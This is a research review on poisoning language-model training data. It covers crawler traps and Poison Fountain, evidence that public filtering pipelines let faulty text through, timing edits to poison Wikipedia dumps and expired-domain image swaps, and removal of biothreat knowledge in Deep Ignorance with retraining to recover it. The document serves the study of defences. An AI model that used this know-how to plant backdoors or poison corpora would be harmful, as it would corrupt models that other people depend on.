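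Planted preferences do not always fade. The 2024 paper *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports that they survived clean post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Its poison covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, so each preference had a much smaller share of the poison than in Graf and colleagues' models. Too little poison therefore cannot explain why preferences faded in the Graf models. The two teams used different post-training data, and the 2024 poison always took the form of a chat, but neither experiment shows which difference mattered. Developers therefore cannot count on post-training to remove opinions that get past a filter.

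No one has yet followed the same planted documents from a web page, through the filters, to a change in a finished model. In their training experiments, both the agent team and Graf and colleagues mixed the poison into web text that had already been through a pipeline. Nobody knows how much of the technical prose that worked so well on the agents would have passed the filters.

### Tools that feed bad text to crawlers

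Some website owners already serve useless or faulty text to AI crawlers on purpose, which gives researchers a sample they did not write themselves. In January 2025 a pseudonymous programmer released Nepenthes. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, it traps crawlers in an endless series of random pages that link back to the trap. Site owners can use it to keep crawlers away from real content or to waste the crawler operators' time and computing power. Gergely Nagy, who built a similar trap called Iocaine, said AI crawlers were taking up nearly all of his server's bandwidth, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*.

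Poison Fountain is meant to harm the models themselves. It generates new faulty text or code for every request, and website owners can set up their servers to pass a crawler's requests on to it. In January 2026 Futurism reported that the people behind the project say on its website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence is a threat to humanity, and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An organiser argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that is already available worldwide. According to Red Hot Cyber, five people are involved, some of whom work for major American AI companies, and the idea was largely inspired by Anthropic's research on small numbers of poisoned documents.

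Other people spread Poison Fountain's text for different reasons. The documentation of *Miasma*, a crawler trap that serves the text, tells website owners that AI companies are "already stealing your work". A person who pays to serve pages to unwanted crawlers has a reasonable complaint, and some of these tools target only misbehaving crawlers. By default, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an unaffiliated add-on for forum software, lists its poisoned pages in robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to skip, so crawlers that obey the file don't fetch them. But if the poison works, it will also affect people who use the models and had no say in how companies collected the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of this kind of collateral damage.

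### Faulty code that passes as real code

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three researchers read a sample of 322, looking for nonexistent functions, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one of these defects in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program recorded a value as missing whenever it was present. A sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist. The researchers agreed closely on which documents were defective. Ordinary code has bugs too, and they did not audit any in the same way, so the 66.5% does not measure how much worse Poison Fountain's code is.

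They then ran the code through the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open programming models. The pipeline removes markup, near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of files taken directly from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Filtering did not noticeably improve the code, since 65.2% of the audited files it kept were defective.

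The result is unsurprising given what the pipeline checks. Nearly all of Poison Fountain's code (99.7%) followed the grammar of its programming language. A program with two branches swapped has the same length, punctuation and grammar as the correct version. The comparison assumes that the code would reach a public repository, because StarCoder2's data comes from repositories, not web pages. At least one other tool already uploads such code to GitHub.

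### Text pipelines and the form of a page

How much text survived filtering depended heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the pipelines behind three public datasets, DCLM-baseline (DCLM), FineWeb and C4, and ran planted and real text through them. The table shows the share of each that survived.

| Text | DCLM | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
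| Nepenthes, imitating books | 2.0% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web pages | 2.0% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Pages from the finished FineWeb dataset | 1.2% | 84.8% | 79.6% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

FineWeb kept a smaller share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary English web pages, while C4 kept a slightly larger share. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. Both filters kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of all unfiltered web pages, but that comparison is misleading because only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English and all three pipelines remove other languages.

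FineWeb's apparent success at removing Poison Fountain's text has little to do with the errors in that text. A single rule, which requires most words in a document to contain a letter, caused 97.2% of the removals. Most of the text looks like technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols and so often fails this rule. Genuine documentation fails it even more often. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the Poison Fountain text in this style but only 0.3% of genuine documentation from seven open-source projects. Most of the Poison Fountain text that FineWeb kept must therefore have been in other styles, such as news reports. Of the 27 audited text documents that FineWeb kept, 23 were defective.

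DCLM let through only 0.1% of the Poison Fountain text, the lowest share of any filter tested, but it also rejected 99.8% of the real documentation and nearly 99% of the pages that FineWeb's developers had already chosen as good. A developer who relied on DCLM to keep poison out would lose most of the material from which a model could learn to use software correctly. Exempting documentation from the filter would also let in faulty text written in the same style.

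The crawler traps show more directly how much a page's form affects whether it survives filtering. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the pages from one blogger's trap, a far higher share than it kept from Nepenthes. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues copied the trap's page layout and filled it with text from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in some sample text. Its output is plausible in short stretches but makes no sense as a whole. The pipeline kept 91.9% of these nonsense pages. It kept 16.4% when the team removed the punctuation at the end of each paragraph, and 0.3% when they shortened the paragraphs instead.

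Rules that check surface features are useful against menus, lists of links and broken pages, which rarely consist of complete sentences. They miss false sentences, which can have the same surface features as true ones. For example, changing "Houston" to "Fort Worth" in a baseball report changes nothing these rules measure, so catching the error requires some knowledge of baseball teams.

Learned quality classifiers did no better than fixed rules. One that rates the educational value of pages gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's pages, 1.21 against 1.14. DCLM's classifier, tested separately from the rest of its pipeline, would have kept 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English web pages. The classifiers had learned to favor text that looks like useful pages, and Poison Fountain's text is written in the style of a software manual.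 A filter that removes improbable text would not have helped either, because Poison Fountain's text was more predictable to a language model than FineWeb's.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested three published sets of poisoned documents that earlier researchers had shown to change a model's behaviour. The sets planted backdoors in a film-review classifier, a code-completion model and a chat assistant. The rates at which poisoned documents and clean versions of them survived filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often.

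All of these pipelines are public. Commercial laboratories do not publish theirs in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Their filters may well be better, but any that judge pages by their style would have the same blind spot.

### How much has reached real datasets

Some of this output has already entered Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues searched its index for eight addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated text. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three of them: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The other five contributed nothing, for reasons including blocked crawlers and pages that loaded their text only in a browser.

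The true total is higher. Two sites run by Iocaine's developer, which no Reddit post in the study had mentioned, supplied another 4,353 documents. Websites that pass on Poison Fountain's output serve it from their own addresses, where the search would not find it. Searching for the text itself doesn't help, because Poison Fountain generates new text each time. None of the errors the researchers confirmed appeared twice in their 2,000 documents.

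A page in Common Crawl may not reach a training dataset, so the team also searched FineWeb, a downloadable training dataset. They scanned more than 443 million of its documents, from two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages, and found one of those pages. Its text includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The filtering tests predict about one surviving page, since the reproduced FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of the archived pages from the Nepenthes maze.

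One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model. It proves that text from a crawler trap can reach a released dataset, but so far very little seems to have done so.

Nobody has trained a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its effect is unknown. A few hundred of its documents may not do much. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor all paired the same trigger with the same response, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are all different and do not reinforce one another. They probably act more like general noise, and Halder and colleagues found that general damage grows with the share of poison in the data. If so, Poison Fountain would need to supply a substantial part of a corpus to have much effect. A smaller share could be enough if a model learned a general habit of writing slightly faulty code from many unrelated examples, but nobody has tested this.

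### Checking content and origin

Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of detecting the errors themselves, with poor results. Checking whether a program refers to functions that do not exist takes little effort, but real code fails the check about as often as Poison Fountain's. Among files that used Python's standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's referred to something that was not in it, compared with 3.8% of real ones. A program that looked for invented names by comparing each name with a list of known ones wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names.

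They also gave six language models the same instructions as the human readers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. The models were better at spotting false facts than broken logic, which requires reading the whole document. None of the six was among the strongest models available by late 2026, and a stronger one would probably do better. But a developer would have to run it on billions of documents, so the cost per document matters as much as accuracy.

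Other proposals filter text by where it came from instead of what it claims. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, extraction software that recognises comments and either removes them or filters them separately from the main page. This would address the weakness they found, in which a comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. It would also remove useful corrections and answers, and it would not help with a page that is poisoned throughout.

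Provenance could help in a similar way. Graf and colleagues propose giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and the agent team also recommends preferring trusted sources to anonymous web text. Such pages make up about 0.8% of the crawl by Graf and colleagues' figures (23% of 3.4%), so a developer could drop them all and lose little data. Neither team tested this approach, and an attacker could respond by creating accounts.

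A developer could also block addresses that people have publicly identified as serving poison, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. Using the Reddit posts they studied, a developer would have found all three sites in their main count but missed Iocaine's two sites, which accounted for 88.5% of the captured documents. Blocking known addresses is still worth doing because it takes almost no effort.

Another untested proposal from Graf and colleagues is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat comments that appeared between crawls as riskier than text that had been there for years. Most new comments are honest, so a comment's newness is a better reason to inspect it than to delete it. The comparison also cannot help with a page first crawled after the attack. It might be more effective against Poison Fountain, since a page that returns completely different text on every visit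 should stand out, although some legitimate pages also change often.

Developers can check what code does as well as read it, which Zhang and colleagues recommend but have not tried. Running a program would expose some invented functions and other errors that make it crash. It would not expose the program that recorded present values as missing, if that program finished without reporting an error. Catching that kind of error requires a test that specifies the right output, and much of the code on the web comes without one.

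## Frozen datasets and corpora built from chosen sources

A developer who doubts that filters can detect poisoned data can instead train on a frozen corpus built from chosen sources. Freezing the corpus keeps out anything an attacker writes or alters later, and choosing the sources limits who could have written the text already in it.

### Datasets that changed after someone checked them

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that many seemingly fixed datasets could still change. LAION-400M and COYO-700M, two collections for training image models, list captions and the web addresses of the matching images. Users download the images themselves. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that about $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of either dataset, which is roughly 40,000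 images in LAION-400M.

An attacker might need far fewer images. The team replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the model trained on it misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains and, without serving any images, recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

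"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes publishing a cryptographic hash of each image so that download software can discard any image that has changed. This stops attackers from replacing images after a dataset is compiled, but it also discards images with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Six of the datasets the paper examined, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes, and the most widely used download tool can check them. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

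Text datasets can avoid this problem by distributing the text itself, but it still matters when the text is copied. When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, it copied its English articles twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied, and edit it shortly before. The team used records of how quickly editors undo vandalism to estimate that such edits could have ended up in the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Wikipedia's limits on editing would prevent an attack that large, but an attacker might need to edit only a few hundred articles.

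One remedy is to copy the articles in random order. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a badly timed edit. A second remedy is to hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The team estimated that a one-day window would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute window. The delay makes the copy slightly older and requires someone to decide which moderators to trust. Neither remedy helps against an edit that nobody notices.

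Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the weakness, but its current copying system only partly addresses it. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in the task tracker of Wikipedia's parent organisation, records a move to monthly copies and a new export system. The new system builds its files from a stream of page changes, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, so it should not depend on reading articles in a fixed order. But the old system still produces the standard file of current articles, a natural choice for training. The engineers gave stability, not poisoning, as a reason for the change.

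### What a frozen dataset preserves

Freezing also preserves whatever was already in the dataset. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes how LAION withdrew a dataset after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, then released it again with the suspected material removed. The crawler-trap page in the FineWeb crawl will likewise remain in every exact copy of that crawl.

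The advantage is that reviewers can examine the same files that developers train on, and later users can reuse the reviewers' work. Whether it is practical to read the whole collection depends mainly on its size. Suppose a reviewer reads 250 words a minute and works 1,600 hours a year. A 2,500-word encyclopedia article then takes ten minutes and a 500-word web page takes two. The table compares 50,000 articles, the number used to seed the synthetic corpus SYNTH, with a billion web pages.

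Common Corpus is an openly licensed collection that Mozilla's *Open Data Flows PCL* (2026) puts at 500 million documents and 2 trillion tokens, an average of about 4,000 tokens per document.

| Collection | Documents | Reviewer-hours | Reviewers needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen encyclopedia articles | 50,000 | 8,300 | 5 |
| Web pages | 1 billion | 33 million | 21,000 |
| Common Corpus | 500 million | 100 million | 62,500 |

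A small team could read the articles, but checking the facts in them would take additional time. Common Corpus comes from chosen sources, but it is too large for anyone to read in full.

Reading a sample helps much more with the small collection. If 250 of the 50,000 articles were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them and would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. If 250 of Common Corpus's documents were poisoned, a random sample of a million would have only a 39% chance of including one, and reading it would take 125 reviewers a full year. The reviewer would also have to recognise the poison, which would be hard with something like the praise for Marlow pencils.

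### Openly licensed collections

The largest collections of chosen sources exist mainly for legal reasons. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that allow anyone to reuse it. Common Corpus has a similar aim but covers more languages. It had grown to about 2.27 trillion tokens by March 2026, according to the Techdirt article *An Open Training Set For AI Goes Global*. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch collection of data chosen based on its usefulness, lawfulness and potential harm.

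Open licences help with security in one way, by letting a publisher legally distribute the text itself instead of a list of links. But a licence only establishes what people may do with a document, and an attacker can put an open licence on a poisoned page.

Who can add text to the sources matters more. *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (Willison, 2024) lists the contents of the first full release of Common Corpus. The last column of the table is a rough judgement about access.

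| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens | Share | Who could add text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain books and newspapers, Wikisource | 927 billion | 46% | Mostly long-dead authors and their publishers; volunteers on Wikisource |
| Government financial and legal documents | 388 billion | 19% | Public bodies, and companies that file documents |
| Open-source code from GitHub | 335 billion | 17% | Almost anyone with an account |
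| Academic work | 222 billion | 11% | Researchers, with checks that vary by repository |
| Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts, StackExchange and other websites | 132 billion | 7% | Almost anyone |

Almost anyone could therefore contribute to sources that supply nearly a quarter of the tokens. Those two parts contain about 467 billion tokens. The 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000, less than a millionth as many. Outsiders could contribute to the Common Pile in similar ways, through wikis, StackExchange, GitHub discussions and public chat logs.

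Some legal checks may keep out poison by accident. Kandpal and colleagues wanted to avoid text that someone had copied and relicensed without permission, so they checked the 1,000 largest web domains in their openly licensed web data by hand and kept only those where all the content had a suitable licence. They also chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. A new website full of poisoned pages would be unlikely to pass, but a poisoned page on an approved site might, because the team approved whole sites. The team avoided text written by language models because its legal status was unclear, which also means developers who use the dataset don't have to trust those models.

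Developers may process old books with modern software before adding them to a corpus. Langlais and colleagues built a tool from Meta's Llama 3 model to correct errors in scanned text, but on badly damaged pages it sometimes rewrites passages instead. A developer who uses those pages has to trust Llama 3 as well as the original publisher.

### How models trained on open text compare

Models trained on openly licensed text do fairly well against others trained on the same amount of data. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on filtered Common Pile text beat those trained on the other openly licensed collections on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model was better at science and academic questions. The Common Pile model was clearly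 worse at everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sports.

The team then trained Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens. Comma beat earlier web-trained models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and did especially well at programming. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most of the benchmarks.

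Common Corpus's results are more mixed. Langlais and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model that scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, close to the 79.9% for Google's Gemma 3 1B. But on a test of choosing the right ending to a story from two options, where guessing would give 50%, it scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%. Langlais and colleagues call the models comparable, which seems fair for grammar but generous for the story test.

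### Text from before a given date

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date, so that the models learn nothing about later events. Historians can use these models to study the past, and economists can test the models' forecasts against outcomes that were not in the training data. The method should also be a strong defence against poisoning, because an attacker today cannot add articles to newspapers printed before that date.

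In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's libraries. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared both with two modern models on school science questions (ARC) and on choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

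| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

Part of the gap comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same design and computing power. The twin scored higher than talkie on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Bad scans probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned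 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70%.

Keeping out later text proved difficult even though nobody was trying to get it in. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the TypewriterLM leak to a publication that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library's catalogue gave only the starting year, so later volumes passed the date filter. The *Wieszcz-XIX* paper (2026), which describes a model trained on pre-1918 Polish, points out that a printed work's date comes from its catalogue record, which someone has to audit. An attacker who can get a false record into the catalogue could similarly get text past a rule that admits text by its source.

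Testing the finished model may not reveal such leaks. After training to follow instructions, one version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated only 0.1% of tested events from after 1913, but it managed just 6.2% of earlier events, which its training text was supposed to cover. A low score on later events therefore does not show that the corpus contained nothing about them.

Researchers also measure how poorly a model predicts accounts of each year, expecting its predictions to worsen after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model, found that predictions worsened gradually, starting before the intended cutoff of 1840. Predictions also worsened in models trained on other old text, whether or not that text ended in 1840, so the measure could not confirm that the cutoff had held.

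### Why developers stay with the web

The strongest argument for web data is that there is much more of it. By Graf and colleagues' count, Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Olmo 3's pretraining. Langlais and colleagues say that Common Corpus alone is large enough to train only small models. They report that recent, publicly documented models were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens.

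Langlais and colleagues think their collection covers only part of the existing open text, and Levine and colleagues estimate they could expand theirs to well over a trillion tokens of historical text. Developers can also repeat the text they have, but with diminishing returns. To train a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues repeated some sources as many as 16 times. Matching Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens with a 2-trillion-token collection would take 18 full passes.

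Mixing in other material can make up some of the difference. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) combined openly licensed text with government websites, other web pages they considered legally low-risk, and text written by models. In tests with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, their dataset clearly beat both Common Corpus and the Common Pile's training mix, and roughly matched FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The best web dataset still did better. But developers who use the added material have to trust web pages and teacher models, and those worried about poisoning would have chosen their sources to avoid doing so.

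## Filtering out one subject: the Deep Ignorance models

A developer can remove one subject from the training data instead of choosing which sources to keep. Text about a subject is easier to find than poison, because people who write about a subject use its vocabulary and rarely try to hide the topic. In the fullest public test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models on what remained.

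The Deep Ignorance team was concerned about misuse. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and a few hundred weight updates usually undo the safeguards that developers add in post-training. The team reasoned that knowledge a model never acquired would be harder to bring out. They worked with proxy knowledge, which is published biology that relates to biological threats but is fairly harmless in itself.

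### A keyword list and a classifier

The first stage of the filter checks each document against a list of technical terms. To build the list, the team had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B extract terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, then check that each was relevant. They dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the corpus.

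In the second stage, the team ran the remaining documents through a small classifier and removed those it flagged as being about the target subject. Most of the classifier's expert-labelled training examples were scientific papers, so the team had a model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the subject in other kinds of writing.

The team's "strong" filter used only the keyword list and deleted every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. On a test set that included web pages, the list caught 98.2% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. The classifier was meant to keep some of the documents flagged by mistake, and adding it in midtraining cut the share removed there to 4.96%.

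Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computing as training one model.

### What the filtered models did not know

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They repeated a few documents in the filtered models' training data so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

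The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 questions with four options each. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer and selects the highest. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

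| Filter | Target subject, options shown | Target subject, options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Keyword list throughout (strong) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keyword list in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

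The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were scored separately. When the options were shown, the strongly filtered model kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because the options still contained some clues. General ability hardly changed. Two of the filtered models beat the unfiltered one on average, mostly because of a single reading test. There is no obvious reason why removing biology would improve reading, so differences of a point or two in this table mean little.

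These models were weak for their size. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the experiment does not show how well the filter would work on a model trained on far more text.

A later experiment on another subject gives some reason for optimism. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, either by deleting whole documents or by deleting only the medical tokens inside them. At the largest size, deleting documents left a model about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When only tokens were deleted, the comparable unfiltered model used less than a seven-thousandth of that computing power. Both methods worked better on larger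 models.

### Training the knowledge back in

To simulate an attacker who has downloaded the model, O'Brien and colleagues then retrained it for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the target subject. Scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model, according to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best post-training safeguards.

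One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a subject. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change what the filtered models knew about the target subject. A filtered model can still use the removed knowledge when a prompt supplies it. Circuit breaking addressed this weakness, which is partly why the two methods worked well together.

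Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that retraining on 305 million tokens costs about $50, so resisting that much is less impressive than it sounds. They describe this as enough to recover the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models had still not caught up when the run ended. Full recovery would therefore cost more than $50, though perhaps not much more. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think the harder part for an attacker would be getting good text on the subject, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

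Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the removed data restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80, even for the largest model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining at intervals to push the model's weights away from predicting such text. Training their 1-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered one then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

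### Adding false documents

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers on the target subject in two ways. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms in ways meant to seem plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with jumbled school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the midtraining data of strongly filtered models.

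Adding the false documents did not noticeably improve on filtering alone. The models learned the real subject slightly more slowly during retraining, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on other tests the false documents raised scores more often than they lowered them. The team suspects that the biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that did not form a coherent false belief.

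That second explanation somewhat supports the idea that Poison Fountain's unrelated errors do not reinforce one another, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who repeats one claim. Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs with synthetic documents, so the failure may reflect how this team wrote its documents.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Maini et al. and Li et al. had found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien et al. ran further tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini et al. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

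*Deep Ignorance* proposes that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour requires. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that has not read them cannot easily work it out. Being rude takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any text. A model may also need to have seen toxic text to recognise and avoid it. Separate experiments address whether this applies to text about misbehaving AI.

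Rathi and Radford found that filtering a subject out of the training data does not necessarily make a model harder to control. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model whose training data had medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that telling a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one is easier than judging whether a sentence is toxic.

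### What laboratories say about their own models

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it measured the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive" (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

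*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous biology, and roughly halved the amount of data from several other biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not had its biology data reduced in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". This is weak evidence against removing a subject altogether, since halving a large body of biology text still leaves a lot for a model to learn from.

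Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test, published by Anthropic as *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code or prose. They did not test whether retraining would restore the harmful knowledge.

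Anthropic does not seem to have made filtering its main defence. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, wrote on X in 2026 that removing only narrowly dangerous information had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei expected the problem to grow as models do more of their own research with tools, and said that Anthropic preferred classifiers that screen users' requests and models' answers. The post included no measurements, so Wei's account is hard to compare with the results of O'Brien and colleagues.

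In October 2026, before releasing the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese company Moonshot similarly removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in post-training, so the drop provides little evidence about filtering in pretraining.

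### Why poison is harder to remove than a subject

The Deep Ignorance filter worked even though it probably missed tens of thousands of documents. In its most lenient setting, the two-stage filter removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely than not to be about the target subject. This removed 0.94% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 3.9 million. If the keyword list caught roughly that many target documents and missed 2% of all target documents, then about 80,000 got through. That is more than 300 times the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor, yet the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the answer options were scored separately.

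The documents the filter missed did little harm, probably because they covered many different facts. A model that learned one in a hundred of those facts would barely score higher on the test. But poisoned documents all train the model to learn the same thing, which may be all an attacker needs.

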